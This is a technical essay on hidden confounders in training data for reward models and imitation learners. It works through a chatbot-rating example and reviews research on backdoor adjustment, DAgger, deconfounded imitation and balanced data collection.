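The solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. The company could estimate the error rate by checking the expertise of a small sample of raters. The method fails if the errors depend on the rating. This would happen, for example, if the company assumed that anyone who approves a detailed answer must be an expert.

This calculation is easy with two kinds of answer but not with thousands of words. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, looked for an approximation that works for text. They first confirmed the problem by adding errors to the gender labels in their Twitter data. When gender was strongly linked to city in the training data but only weakly in the test data, adjustment with correct labels raised the F1 score (an accuracy measure that accounts for both false alarms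 and misses) from 0.79 to 0.85. This gain shrank quickly as they added errors.

They then trained a separate classifier to predict gender from tweets, which was wrong about 20% of the time. Such errors make the correlation between gender and city look weaker than it is. Landeiro and Culotta estimated the true correlation from the classifier's error rate, then changed some of the predicted genders until the correlation in the data matched the estimate. This improved the F1 score by 0.10 to 0.15 when the link between gender and city changed most, and the result was close to that of adjusting with the actual labels. Discarding people whose predicted gender was uncertain helped by a few points at most.

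The correction needs a fairly good gender classifier. When the classifier's F1 score fell below about 0.65, the correction gave worse results than the uncorrected predictions. The correction was also less successful on a second dataset, where the task was to recognise smokers from their tweets. When the link between smoking and gender stayed the same, even adjusting with the actual gender labels was about five points worse than not adjusting.

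Landeiro and Culotta (2018) later added more realistic conditions in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, using six datasets, including some with several confounders and some in which the link changed gradually without their intervention. Other researchers studied medical notes, where the confounder is the institution each note comes from. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) found the method suitable for such notes, but its effect depended on the text representation and on which way the link changed. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) applied Landeiro and Culotta's test design to text representations from large pretrained models. The toolkit by Tan and colleagues continues this work.

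### Choosing which variables to record

Since the company can't record everything, it should start with factors that are strongly related to both the input and the label. Leaving out a factor that splits raters into two groups causes an error equal to the difference between the groups' approval rates for a kind of answer, multiplied by the difference between one group's share of those ratings and its share of all raters. Experts' approval rate for detailed answers is 0.6 higher than novices', and experts give 80% of the ratings of detailed answers but make up 50% of raters, so the error is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Suppose the approval rate for detailed answers is 0.1 higher among raters over 40 than among younger raters, and the older group's share of those ratings is five percentage points higher than its share of all raters. Leaving out age would then cause an error of only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

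Adjusting for a recorded variable can create an error where none existed if that variable is a consequence of the input. Suppose the company assigns answers at random, so there is no confounding. Raters finish 40% of detailed answers and 80% of plain ones, and they approve 80% of the answers they finish and 40% of the others. Approval is then 0.56 for detailed answers and 0.72 for plain ones, so the company should prefer plain answers. If it adjusts for whether the rater finished reading, it gets an approval rate of 0.64 for both. Detail affects approval only by changing how often raters finish, so the adjustment removes its effect.

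A common effect of two variables, which statisticians call a *collider*, also causes trouble. Suppose approval is 0.60 for both kinds of answer, and the company audits some of the ratings. It is more likely to audit a rating if the answer is detailed, and also if the rater disapproved:

| | Approved | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 50% audited | 90% audited |
| Plain | 10% audited | 50% audited |

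Plain answers are rarely audited unless the rater disapproved of them, so approval among audited ratings is 0.45 for detailed answers and 0.23 for plain ones. Adjusting for the audit gives approval rates of 0.69 and 0.50, a false gap of 0.19. A company can make the same mistake without adjusting for anything, by training only on audited ratings because they seem more reliable.

A collider can arise before the rating. Suppose a rater's shift determines which answers they see, their generosity determines how often they approve, and shift and generosity are unrelated. If both affected who got a bonus last month, shift and generosity become related among the raters who got it. Adjusting for the bonus would then introduce confounding.

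The standard rule for choosing variables is the *back-door criterion*. According to the survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning*, none of the chosen variables can be a consequence of the input, and together they must block every path between input and label that begins with an arrow into the input. To apply the rule, the company must know which variables influence which, and it cannot learn this from the strength of the correlations alone.

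### Only causes, or everything available?

In a benchmark study of 16 real tabular datasets, Nastl and Hardt found that models did better in new environments when they used every available variable than when they used only the causes of what they were predicting. This is evidence against some researchers' argument that a model should receive only causes, because causal relationships are more likely to stay the same in new conditions. To explain the finding, Reddy and colleagues argue that the extra variables can act as *proxies*, which carry information about unrecorded confounders.

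They illustrate this with a simulation in which an input and a hidden factor both cause the outcome, and the average level of the hidden factor differs between environments. Within each environment, the outcome rises with the input, but environments with higher inputs have lower outcomes. A model trained on the input alone therefore learns that the outcome falls as the input rises. Adding summary statistics of the input for each environment was enough for the model to learn the correct direction. Adding a variable with information about the hidden factor improved predictions further.

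Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, reached a less favourable conclusion about using all available variables. They trained neural networks on six datasets, most of them medical images, and found that networks given every variable performed poorly when the training data contained strong spurious correlations that no one had adjusted for. Both findings may be right, because a proxy helps if its relationship to the label holds in the new environment, and Gowda and colleagues deliberately tested what happens when such relationships change.

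They had more success when they used the records to resample the training data according to a causal diagram. This even worked for some unrecorded confounders if the data included a variable, such as a biomarker, through which the disease affected the image. An intermediate variable can therefore be worth recording, even though it would be wrong to treat it as a confounder.

The choice also depends on what the model is for. A forecaster may use any variable that will be available when the model is used and whose relationship to the label will stay the same. A company that wants to know what will happen if it *changes* its answers needs variables that satisfy the back-door criterion. Health researchers combine the two ideas. *Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment* describes algorithms that search patient records for many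 possible proxies, but only among variables from before the treatment, which the treatment can't have caused. According to the paper, a growing number of studies find that this often controls confounding better than using variables chosen by experts alone. The search could still select colliders like last month's bonus.

### Known confounders in language-model training

Loghmani examined whether a company could fine-tune a language model on its ordinary logs instead of running experiments. The first test used headlines from the news site Upworthy, which had compared alternative headlines in randomised A/B tests. To imitate ordinary logs, Loghmani kept one headline from each test and trained a 12-billion-parameter model to predict the headline's click rate. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this model scored 0.74 at picking the better of two headlines, while a model trained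 on the randomised comparisons scored 0.82. Larger models did better with both kinds of data, but the gap stayed about the same. Not all of this gap is due to confounding, since the imitation logs contained only about a quarter as many headlines.

The month of publication was a likely confounder, because click rates rose and fell with the news and the audience. But Loghmani did not correct for it on these data. A change of editors could also have made the headlines better in some months, and a correction would then have removed part of the effect that the model was supposed to learn.

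Loghmani therefore tested corrections on simulated outcomes for real sports headlines. A headline's performance was the sum of its sentiment (how positive it sounded), the popularity of the team it mentioned, and noise. The goal was to train a model to write positive headlines without just naming popular teams. In one scenario popularity was unrelated to sentiment, and in the other it was much higher for negative headlines. Loghmani either gave the reward model popularity as an input, in the text or as a number, or estimated popularity's effect and subtracted it from performance before training. The estimate relied on an instrumental variable, something that affects popularity but has no other connection to performance.

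| What the reward model learned from | Average sentiment, popularity unrelated | Average sentiment, popularity related |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, without correction | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Performance, with popularity in the text | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Performance, with popularity as a number | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Performance minus the estimated effect of popularity | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |

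Before this training, the model's headlines had an average sentiment of 0.45. Giving the reward model the confounder as an input worked fairly well in the first scenario but hardly at all in the second, probably because of poor overlap. In the second scenario, the headline almost completely determined the popularity value, so the reward model had few examples from which to learn their separate effects.

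Subtraction worked in both scenarios, but it assumes that popularity adds the same amount to every headline's performance. It could not represent a confounder like expertise, which reverses the effect of detail. The result for the second scenario also depends on why sentiment and popularity are related. Loghmani's explanation is that sad events attract more readers, which would make popularity a confounder and the correction right. But the simulation calculates popularity from the headline's own sentiment. If negative headlines attracted the readers, popularity would be a consequence of the headline, and the total effect of positive sentiment on performance would be slightly negative (1 − 0.1 × 10.5 = −0.05). The corrected model would then write headlines that perform slightly worse.

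## When can data be collected on deployment inputs?

The corrections in the previous section all need a record of the hidden factor or of something related to it. Deployment-matched data needs no such record, because it averages over expertise, age and every other hidden factor in the right proportions, including factors nobody at the company has thought of. However, a company can easily match the inputs without matching the hidden factors.

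### What has to match

Suppose the company runs a trial in deployment C, where the chatbot sets the level of detail regardless of the user and one user in five is an expert. It collects questions and answers from the trial and sends them to its usual raters, half of whom are experts. The inputs now match those in deployment. But if the routing software still sends detailed answers mostly to expert raters, approval is 78% for detailed answers and 54% for plain ones, as before. If the company turns the software off and assigns answers to raters at random, approval is 60% for both. Users in C would approve 42% of detailed answers and 54% of plain ones, so the first set of ratings favors the wrong kind of answer and the second fails to show that users prefer plain ones.

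Unfamiliar inputs cause some failures. For example, safety training on chat prompts did not carry over to agent tasks. Matching the training inputs to the deployment inputs fixes only failures of this kind.

The company could instead ask the chatbot's own users for ratings. This works if everyone replies, or if those who reply are typical of all users. In deployment B, half of the users are experts, and approval is 0.60 for both detailed and plain answers. If experts rate 30% of the answers they get and novices rate 10%, three quarters of the ratings come from experts, and approval appears to be 0.75 for detailed answers and 0.65 for plain ones. The company could reduce this error by asking a random sample of users and following up with those who don't reply.

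The mix of hidden factors matters even more when a model learns from recorded actions. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that observes some context, such as the patient's type, but learns from an expert's records that omit it. Suppose an expert caregiver always uses one method for type A patients and another for type B, and the log records only that the caregiver used method 1 for 70% of patients. If 70% of the patients in the log were type A, method 1 must be the one for type A. But if the log may come from a clinic with a different mix, method 1 could be the one for type B. An agent that guesses wrong will use the wrong method for every patient.

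Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever the mix may have changed by an unknown amount and the context does not affect how the situation develops after each action. The log is then generally useless for imitation, but imitation is possible if the context does not affect what counts as success. An agent that also receives rewards in deployment can use the log even when the mix has changed, because it can tell from the rewards which interpretation of the log is right.

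### A little deployment data among a lot of other data

Developers rarely replace all their old data. The company might add some ratings from deployment B to the original ones and train on everything together. The model then learns an average of the two sets, weighted by their sizes:

| Share of ratings from B | Estimate for detailed answers | Estimate for plain answers | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
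| 0% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

If a tenth of the ratings come from B, the estimate for detailed answers falls only from 0.78 to 0.76, however many ratings there are. To reduce the false gap to 0.05, the company would need about four ratings from B for every old rating.

It does much better if it marks the source of each rating and gives the marker to the model, which can then learn separate approval rates for B. With even nine ratings of each kind of answer from B, the typical error in the estimated gap would be slightly smaller than the 0.24 in the old data. Real answers differ in far more ways than their level of detail, so a real reward model would need many more ratings. The model could still learn useful things from the old data, such as what a factual error looks like, if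 these are the same in both places.

A source marker can also do harm if the model comes to rely on the source instead of the evidence in the input. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in medical images, where the model could identify the source without a marker. They used chest X-rays from four hospital datasets of 100,000 to 243,000 images each. For each of nine labels, most of them diseases, they trained one neural network on images from one hospital and another on images from that hospital and a second one. They tested both networks on both hospitals, measuring accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital. They then compared the two networks on the lowest of these four figures, known as *worst-group accuracy*.

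Adding images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or about 43%. These images should have been ideal additional data, since half of the test groups came from that hospital. When Compton and colleagues kept the training set the same size by replacing some of the first hospital's images with images from the second, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

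They attribute this to diseases being more common in some datasets than in others. Pneumonia, for example, appeared in 6.8% of images in one dataset and 1.3% in another. Once the two are combined, recognising the hospital helps to predict the disease, and the hospital is easy to recognise. A network given only the central 8 × 8 pixels of an image could tell with 99.6% accuracy which of two pairs of hospitals it came from. If a network uses this shortcut, it should get better at recognising disease at the hospital where disease is common and worse at the other, with the opposite pattern for healthy patients. Compton and colleagues found such a pattern in 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell.

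They then discarded images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. In 45 of the 47 cases, this was better than combining the datasets without balancing, but it was also better than using one hospital alone in only 33 of those 45. Balancing lowered accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped, probably because it left fewer images to learn from.

These results depend on the choice of measure. As long as disease rates at each hospital stay the same, a network that takes the hospital into account makes fewer mistakes on average. Zech and colleagues (2018) found that training on two hospitals improved average accuracy on a test set from both. Worst-group accuracy penalises the shortcut heavily because it gives the few patients with pneumonia at one hospital as much weight as the many without it. A hospital that cares most about missed diagnoses may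 well prefer this measure. *When More is Less* is therefore evidence that data from the right place can hurt some groups, but not that it makes average predictions worse. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) later studied the same problem.

### When collection is feasible

A developer can collect data on deployment inputs only after deploying the system or at least running a pilot. A company that plans to sell a chatbot to courts next year has no users to collect ratings from. It could run a pilot in one court, but the ratings would match those collected after the launch only if users in other courts are similar and the chatbot behaves the same way in the pilot as it will after the launch. Training the chatbot on the pilot ratings can also make them stop matching, as happens with the ratings from deployment A.

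Someone must also be able to label the inputs correctly. The child-abuse hotline that Coston and colleagues studied has no correct labels for the calls it screened out, and collecting more calls would not provide them.

Early mistakes have to be tolerable as well. A poor answer from a chatbot usually does little harm, but a hospital can't let an untested model set insulin doses just so that doctors can label its mistakes. It could let the model recommend doses that nobody follows, and compare them with what doctors prescribe. This is safe, but the blood-sugar readings would result from the doctors' doses, and the model's doses would lead to different readings.

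Conditions need to stay stable for long enough to collect data and use it. Consider a chatbot for tax questions that gives every user the same level of detail. In March, 80% of its users are accountants, who have the same tastes as the experts in the chatbot example. Approval is 0.78 for detailed answers and 0.66 for plain ones. By July, only 20% are accountants, and the rest are people who are late with their own tax returns. Approval is then 0.42 for detailed answers and 0.54 for plain ones. A reward model trained on ratings from March would still favor detailed answers in July, even though plain ones would then get higher approval.

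Privacy can rule out collection even when a deployment is running smoothly. A clinic may be unable to let patients' messages leave its systems, so the developer cannot show them to raters. The developer could pay actors to write similar messages, but actors do not have the illnesses that influence both what patients write and which answers help them. Tennenholtz and colleagues list privacy and changes in the features that software records among the reasons why records leave out information an expert used. A clinic that removes ages and diagnoses before sharing its logs may therefore turn recorded factors into hidden ones.

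Finally, the cases that matter most may be too rare to show up in a random sample. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a drug overdose, a sample of 20,000 will contain two on average and has a 14% chance of containing none. The company would have to search for such conversations or write them itself. It should then record how it found or wrote them, because their frequency and the users involved will no longer match deployment.

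### Systems that create their own inputs

All systems whose actions influence what they observe next share the insulin model's difficulty. Their deployment inputs don't exist until the system acts, and records of an expert doing the same job are a poor substitute if the expert had information that the system lacks.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one of which contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from records of the expert, but isn't told where the prize was, will find that whoever opens box 1 gets the prize, and so does whoever opens box 2. It then picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although its real chance is one half. The location of the prize is the hidden factor, which influenced both what the expert did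 and what the expert found. When the model makes the choice, the location no longer influences it, so the right prediction is the interventional one:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = Σ_z P(prize | box 1, z) · P(z) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

In a longer task, the error affects what the model does next. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others each pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. At each step, the imitator chooses a machine based only on the earlier plays and their payouts.

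Suppose a game begins with machine 3, which pays nothing. In the expert's recorded games, the expert's choice is some evidence that machine 3 is the best one, and it outweighs the evidence against it from the failure to pay. Machine 3 is the best machine in a third of these games, compared with a fifth of all games. In the imitator's own games, the first choice is random, so only the failure to pay is informative.

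| Games that begin with machine 3 paying nothing | Machine 3 is the best one | An expert would play machine 3 next |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's recorded games | 33% | 27% |
| The imitator's own games | 8% | 14% |

The identity from the chatbot example also applies here. The input x is the game so far, the label y is the expert's next choice, and the hidden factor z is the best machine. Given the best machine, the expert would play the same way in both rows, and only P(z | x) differs. A model that copies the records perfectly will play machine 3 with probability 27% instead of the correct 14%, and each play adds false evidence that the machine is good.

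Ortega and colleagues show three simulated games of 20 rounds in which the imitator treats its own choices as evidence. It settled on a wrong machine in two of them. In three games where it learned only from the payouts, it ended up playing the best machine most of the time. They note that more data or a larger model would not help. But they expect the effect to be small when observations reveal a lot about the hidden factor. For example, if the imitator can read "best machine" on a sign, it gains nothing from its own earlier choices.

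They point out that the same thing can happen to language models, which learn from text written by people who had information that the models lack. If a restaurant's chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, the guess becomes part of the conversation, and the model then treats it as if it came from someone who had seen the menu.

The error can be easier to notice in a car. In *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, Swamy (2022) describes a *latching effect*, in which an imitator repeats its own past actions. Like the video-game players in the study by Yue and colleagues, human drivers tend to repeat what they just did, so a model learns to copy the last action. Once the model starts to turn, it may keep turning and drive in circles. In simulated control tasks where the expert knew something the imitator couldn't observe, a conventionally trained imitator could perform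 worse when given access to the history.

### Labels for the states a learner reaches

The table suggests a remedy, which is to let the imitator play, and ask the expert what to do next in the games that result. The DAgger algorithm (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, does this in five steps:

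1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first model to imitate the recorded actions.
2. Let the current model do the task, and record the situations it gets into. The expert can take over some of the time, which is useful when early models make many mistakes.
3. For each of these situations, ask the expert which action would have been right.
4. Add these labelled situations to *all* the earlier data, and train a new model on everything.
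5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the model that does best in a validation test.

In the slot-machine example, step 2 produces games in which the imitator happened to start with machine 3 and won nothing. Machine 3 is the best machine in 8% of these games. The expert knows which games those are and answers accordingly, so it names machine 3 in 14% of cases. Ordinary training on these answers produces the right probability without the imitator being told which machine is best. The data are deployment-matched because the imitator's own behaviour determines which games occur with which hidden factor.

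But step 4 also keeps the expert's original games, where the probability is 27%. As in the table of mixed ratings, these games will distort the result until the learner's games far outnumber them. The distortion shrinks as each round adds more of the learner's games. A developer who suspects a hidden factor could remove the original games rather than wait for this.

Ross and colleagues did not design DAgger for hidden factors. They wanted to stop small mistakes from accumulating. If an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, a single mistake may take it into situations for which it has no training, where it makes more. Over T steps, its total cost, J, compared with the expert's can be as bad as

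J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

when each step costs at most 1. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that allows an additional cost of 10. If ε is instead the error rate in the situations that the *imitator* encounters, the bound becomes

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the cost is simply the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, and the additional cost is at most 0.1. The advantage disappears when even an expert could not recover from a mistake, such as driving off a cliff, because u can then be as large as T.

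Ortega and colleagues explain how the problem of accumulating mistakes differs from that of a hidden factor. An imitator that predicted the expert's actions perfectly would have no mistakes to accumulate, so it would hardly need DAgger for its original purpose. With a hidden factor, perfect prediction of the recorded games still gives 27%, and the expert's answers are still needed.

Replaying old records with the learner's choices inserted is not a substitute. If the expert played machine 1 in a recorded game and the learner plays machine 3, the record does not show what machine 3 would have paid. The developer could switch to a recorded game that began with machine 3, but the expert probably chose machine 3 in that game because it was the best machine, which brings the confounding back. Ortega and colleagues stress that this problem would remain even if the records contained every possible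 game.

DAgger requires an expert who knows the hidden factor while labeling, so a recording of the screen is not enough if the expert relied on a weather forecast that wasn't on it. The expert must also be available for every round of training and able to judge situations that no expert would have got into. DAgger also requires someone to let a partly trained model act.

### Less demanding kinds of data

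*Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Vuorio, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three settings by what data the developer can get. In all three, the hidden factor stays the same throughout each attempt at the task.

Recorded demonstrations alone are enough if each one is so long and varied that every action occurs many times in every situation. The developer can then estimate, for each demonstration separately, how the environment responds to each action and how the expert behaves. For instance, in a very long slot-machine game, the expert plays all five machines many times, and the developer can tell from the payouts which one is best. This is a strong assumption for most tasks. For example, a good driver never demonstrates what happens when a car leaves the road.

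If the demonstrations are less varied, the learner can explore the environment itself. Its exploratory actions don't depend on the hidden factor, so they aren't misleading evidence about it. By exploring, it learns to infer the hidden factor from how the environment responds. It then estimates the hidden factor in each of the expert's recordings and learns to imitate the expert with this estimate as an additional input. For example, it could learn how a car slides on ice, work out from recordings which drivers were on icy roads, and then learn to drive slowly when its own car starts to slide.

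Neither approach works if the environment gives no sign of the hidden factor in the places the expert goes. For example, a careful driver who brakes before every icy bend may never slide. In such cases, the developer has to ask the expert for labels, as in DAgger.

A later version of the paper reports tests of the second approach in three simulations: a spacecraft with two of its controls swapped in some attempts, a running robot with a varying target speed, and a four-legged robot with a varying destination. The expert always knew these facts, while the imitator got either a rough signal of them or no information. Plain copying did much worse than an imitator that was given the hidden facts. DAgger quickly came close to that imitator in all three simulations, and the method of Vuorio and colleagues matched DAgger in two and came close in the third. But Vuorio and colleagues generated unlimited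 demonstrations and did not try to limit the amount of data, so the tests do not show how much data the method would need with real robots.

More recent research tries to learn from recordings alone, without exploration. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) consider two hidden factors, one that the expert knows and one that nobody observes. In their example, an airline's pricing experts know about holidays and local events that are missing from the data. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final prices, but the experts don't know these costs when they set the profit margin.

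Swamy explains that wind has a similar effect on a drone. Suppose a pilot tries to fly straight but a persistent wind pushes the drone left. In the recordings, being a little too far left is often followed by going further left, because the wind causes both. An imitator may learn to steer left when it is already too far left, and will then swerve more than the pilot did.

To remove such effects, Shao and colleagues assume that the recorded action at time t is what the expert intended plus noise, and that the noise becomes independent of its earlier values after k steps. The drone's history up to k steps ago then affects where the drone is now but is unrelated to the current gust. It can therefore serve as an instrumental variable, like the one Loghmani used for team popularity. The method looks for a policy π that satisfies

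E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

where a_t is the recorded action and h_t is the history up to time t. In words, if we average over everything that could follow a given *older* history, the policy's actions must equal the recorded ones. The current gust averages out, because the older history gives no information about it. In practice, the algorithm first learns to generate plausible continuations of an older history, and then trains the policy to predict actions from these generated continuations. The policy still receives a history as input, so it can pick up signs of what the expert knew.

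Shao and colleagues trained each method they compared on 40 recordings of 500 steps. Their own method earned the highest rewards in a simulation of airline pricing and in three simulated robot tasks. In the pricing simulation, plain copying did little better than acting at random, whether or not the imitator received the history. Performance fell as the noise lasted longer. When the noise lasted 20 steps (k = 20) in the pricing simulation, their method was hardly better than one that ignored what the experts knew, because events from 20 steps ago give little information about current demand.

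The approach suits developers who can't question experts or let a model explore, but it relies on assumptions that are hard to check. Developers generally can't determine the true value of k from recordings. Noise must also be added to the action and not, say, multiply it, which Shao and colleagues say makes the method unsuitable for many healthcare problems. Their worst-case bound grows with T², as it does for plain copying, so mistakes can still accumulate even though the method removes confounding.

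### Does continual fine-tuning make the problem go away?

A developer might instead launch a model and then fine-tune it on data from its deployment. The model would soon have been trained on its deployment inputs, and further fine-tuning would keep it up to date as conditions change. Kirk and Krueger thought this might be enough for a model that only makes predictions. They were less sure about a model that is trained on fixed data and then acts in the world, because conditions could then change quickly.

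One critic asked why a confused model would not fail at first and then learn from its failures. Kirk and Krueger replied that ordinary fine-tuning would not necessarily remove the confusion. It might instead teach the model the spurious correlations in the new data, so the model would still do well in tests on that data. They thought continual *online* training, in which the model keeps learning from the results of its own actions, would be better, but left open whether it would be enough.

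The chatbot example partly supports both sides. Suppose the reward model starts with scores of 0.78 for detailed answers and 0.54 for plain ones, and the company trains the chatbot to give everyone detailed answers in deployment C. Users approve only 42% of them. After fine-tuning on these ratings, the reward model scores detailed answers at 0.42, the chatbot switches to plain answers, and approval rises to 54%. The critic was right about this case, since the model failed and then recovered.

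Suppose a product team recreates deployment A by letting the chatbot read users' profiles and give most experts detailed answers, while the reward model still doesn't receive the profiles. Fine-tuning on the new ratings would return the scores to 0.78 and 0.54. These scores would pass a test on data from this deployment, but they would still mislead the company about the effect of giving everyone detailed answers.

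Online training can also stop too soon. If 45% of users are experts, giving everyone detailed answers gets an approval rate of 0.57, while giving everyone plain ones would get 0.59. Fine-tuning lowers the score for detailed answers from 0.78 to 0.57, which is still higher than the old score of 0.54 for plain ones. The chatbot therefore keeps giving detailed answers and gets no new ratings of plain ones to correct the old score. The loss in approval is small here, but it would last indefinitely.

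The evidence for online training is better when an expert supplies the labels, as in Vuorio and colleagues' tests of DAgger. Swamy also reports a proof that, under certain conditions, training on the learner's own behaviour is necessary and sufficient for imitating an expert who knows something hidden. One condition is that the learner can eventually work out the hidden fact from what it observes. For example, a car that can't see a stop sign may detect that other cars are slowing down, but more training won't teach it to stop there when the road is empty.

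The company with the chatbot has no expert to ask, but it can keep giving plain answers to some randomly chosen users. It would need about 2,400 ratings of those answers for the difference between 0.59 and 0.57 to be twice its standard error.

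## How does balanced collection make inputs less informative about the hidden factor?

When the company gives plain answers to randomly chosen users, getting a plain answer no longer depends on what kind of user someone is. Balanced collection applies the same idea to all the training data, so that a detailed answer no longer suggests that the rater is an expert. Real collections are often only partly balanced, so it helps to measure how well an answer's level of detail still predicts the rater's expertise.

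### Measuring the clue

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits that the input reveals about the hidden factor:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Before we see the answer, the rater is equally likely to be an expert or a novice, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If the answer is detailed, the rater is an expert with probability 0.8, and the remaining uncertainty is

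−0.8 · log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 · log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits

A plain answer leaves the same uncertainty, so seeing the answer reduces uncertainty by 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. The next table shows the same calculation for other splits.

| Experts' share of ratings, detailed / plain | Mutual information (bits) | False gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.278 | 0.24 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.029 | 0.08 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |

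Going from 80/20 to 60/40 removes nine tenths of the information but leaves a third of the bias. To see why, let d be the amount by which the experts' share of the detailed answers exceeds one half. Approval is then 0.6 + 0.6d for detailed answers and 0.6 − 0.2d for plain ones, so the false gap is 0.8d. Each rater who moves from one kind of answer to the other changes it by the same amount. Uncertainty behaves differently, because it is greatest at 50/50 and its curve is flat at the top. Near balance, the mutual information is approximately

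I(X;Z) ≈ (2 / ln 2) · d² ≈ 2.9 d²

Cutting d to a third therefore cuts the gap to a third but the information to roughly a ninth, so a small number of bits looks safer than it is. Ratings with only 0.01 bits of mutual information still have a false gap of almost 0.05.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a limit that holds for any hidden factor. The error in the approval rate for one kind of answer is at most

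(largest difference between groups' approval rates) × √(½ · ln 2 · D)

where D is the number of bits that this kind of answer reveals (its Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose average over all inputs is the mutual information). For detailed answers at 80/20, the limit is 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.186, and the actual error is 0.18.

*On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) uses mutual information to measure confounding between two features of an image, such as a digit's shape and colour. It compares the distribution of one feature when the other happens to have a certain value with its distribution when someone sets that value. Added up in both directions, the difference equals twice the mutual information, and setting either feature independently of the other brings it to zero. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy,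 Sharma and colleagues, 2022), described correlation as proportional to this measure, but the two are not strictly proportional. In the chatbot example, the correlation between detail and expertise falls from 0.6 at 80/20 to 0.2 at 60/40, in step with the bias, while the mutual information falls much faster. Correlation is therefore the better measure for a developer who wants a number that tracks the bias.

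### Ways to balance a collection

With random assignment, the software picks an answer for each rater by chance. The company does not need to know that expertise matters, or anything else about the raters, but it must control who gets which answer, and the raters must rate every answer they get. If novices skip half of the detailed answers, experts will give two thirds of the remaining ratings, and approval of detailed answers will appear to be 0.70 instead of 0.60.

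Chance also leaves some imbalance. With 100 ratings of each kind of answer, the experts' share will typically be off by five percentage points, which adds an error of about 0.03 to the estimated gap. With 10,000 of each kind, this error is about 0.003. Collecting more data therefore reduces this error, unlike the error that arose when the software routed answers by expertise.

Quotas also remove the chance imbalance. The company stops collecting experts' ratings of detailed answers once it has enough, and does the same for the other combinations of rater and answer. It must know each rater's expertise during collection, but the reward model need not receive it. The experts' share of the ratings can differ from one half, as long as it is the same for both kinds of answer. If experts gave 20% of the ratings for each kind of answer, the model would learn 0.42 and 0.54, the correct figures for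 deployment C.

However, a quota balances only the factor it is set for, so raters' age could still confound the ratings. To prevent this, the company can set quotas for expertise and assign answers at random within each group.

A crossed design includes every combination of input type and hidden factor, so it guarantees overlap and lets the company estimate all four approval rates. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with two values each, crossed with two groups of raters, make 2,048 combinations, which would need 102,400 ratings at 50 per combination. The company can use fewer ratings by crossing the answers with the raters themselves. If every rater judges equal numbers of detailed and plain answers, every stable rater trait is balanced across the two types, even traits nobody has recorded. The company should vary the order of the answers,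 since a rater who has just read a detailed answer may find the next plain one thin.

None of this separates detail from other features of the text that may come with it, such as accuracy. To do that, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose generating two responses to the same prompt that differ in a single feature, so that any preference between them must be due to that feature. This requires writing a longer version of an answer without adding a new fact or changing the tone, and they consider such control over generated text a precondition for the whole approach. They also want the pairs balanced across groups of users. This matters because if experts judge 80% of the pairs, detail will appear to raise approval by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, however well the pairs are written.

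### What a balanced feature can leave behind

Features of a text other than its level of detail can also indicate who the rater is. Suppose the company balances detail, but its software routes answers partly by jargon, sending 80% of the answers with jargon to experts and 80% of the others to novices. Half of the answers at each level of detail contain jargon, which has no effect on approval.

The average approval of detailed and plain answers is now 0.60, as it should be, so a check on detail alone finds nothing wrong. But the reward model reads the whole text. It learns a score of 0.78 for detailed answers with jargon and 0.42 for those without. A chatbot trained on these scores will write detailed answers full of jargon, and its users will approve 60% of them. The mutual information has moved from one feature to another:

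I(detail, jargon; Z) = I(detail; Z) + I(jargon; Z | detail) = 0 + 0.278

Randomly assigning whole answers to raters would have prevented this, because it balances every feature at once. If the answers weren't randomly assigned, the company can train a classifier to predict the rater's expertise, Z, from the full text. H(Z) minus the classifier's average log loss in bits on ratings it has not seen is a lower bound on the mutual information between the text and Z, apart from sampling error. A classifier that does no better than chance is weaker evidence that the text is uninformative about Z, since a better classifier might succeed.

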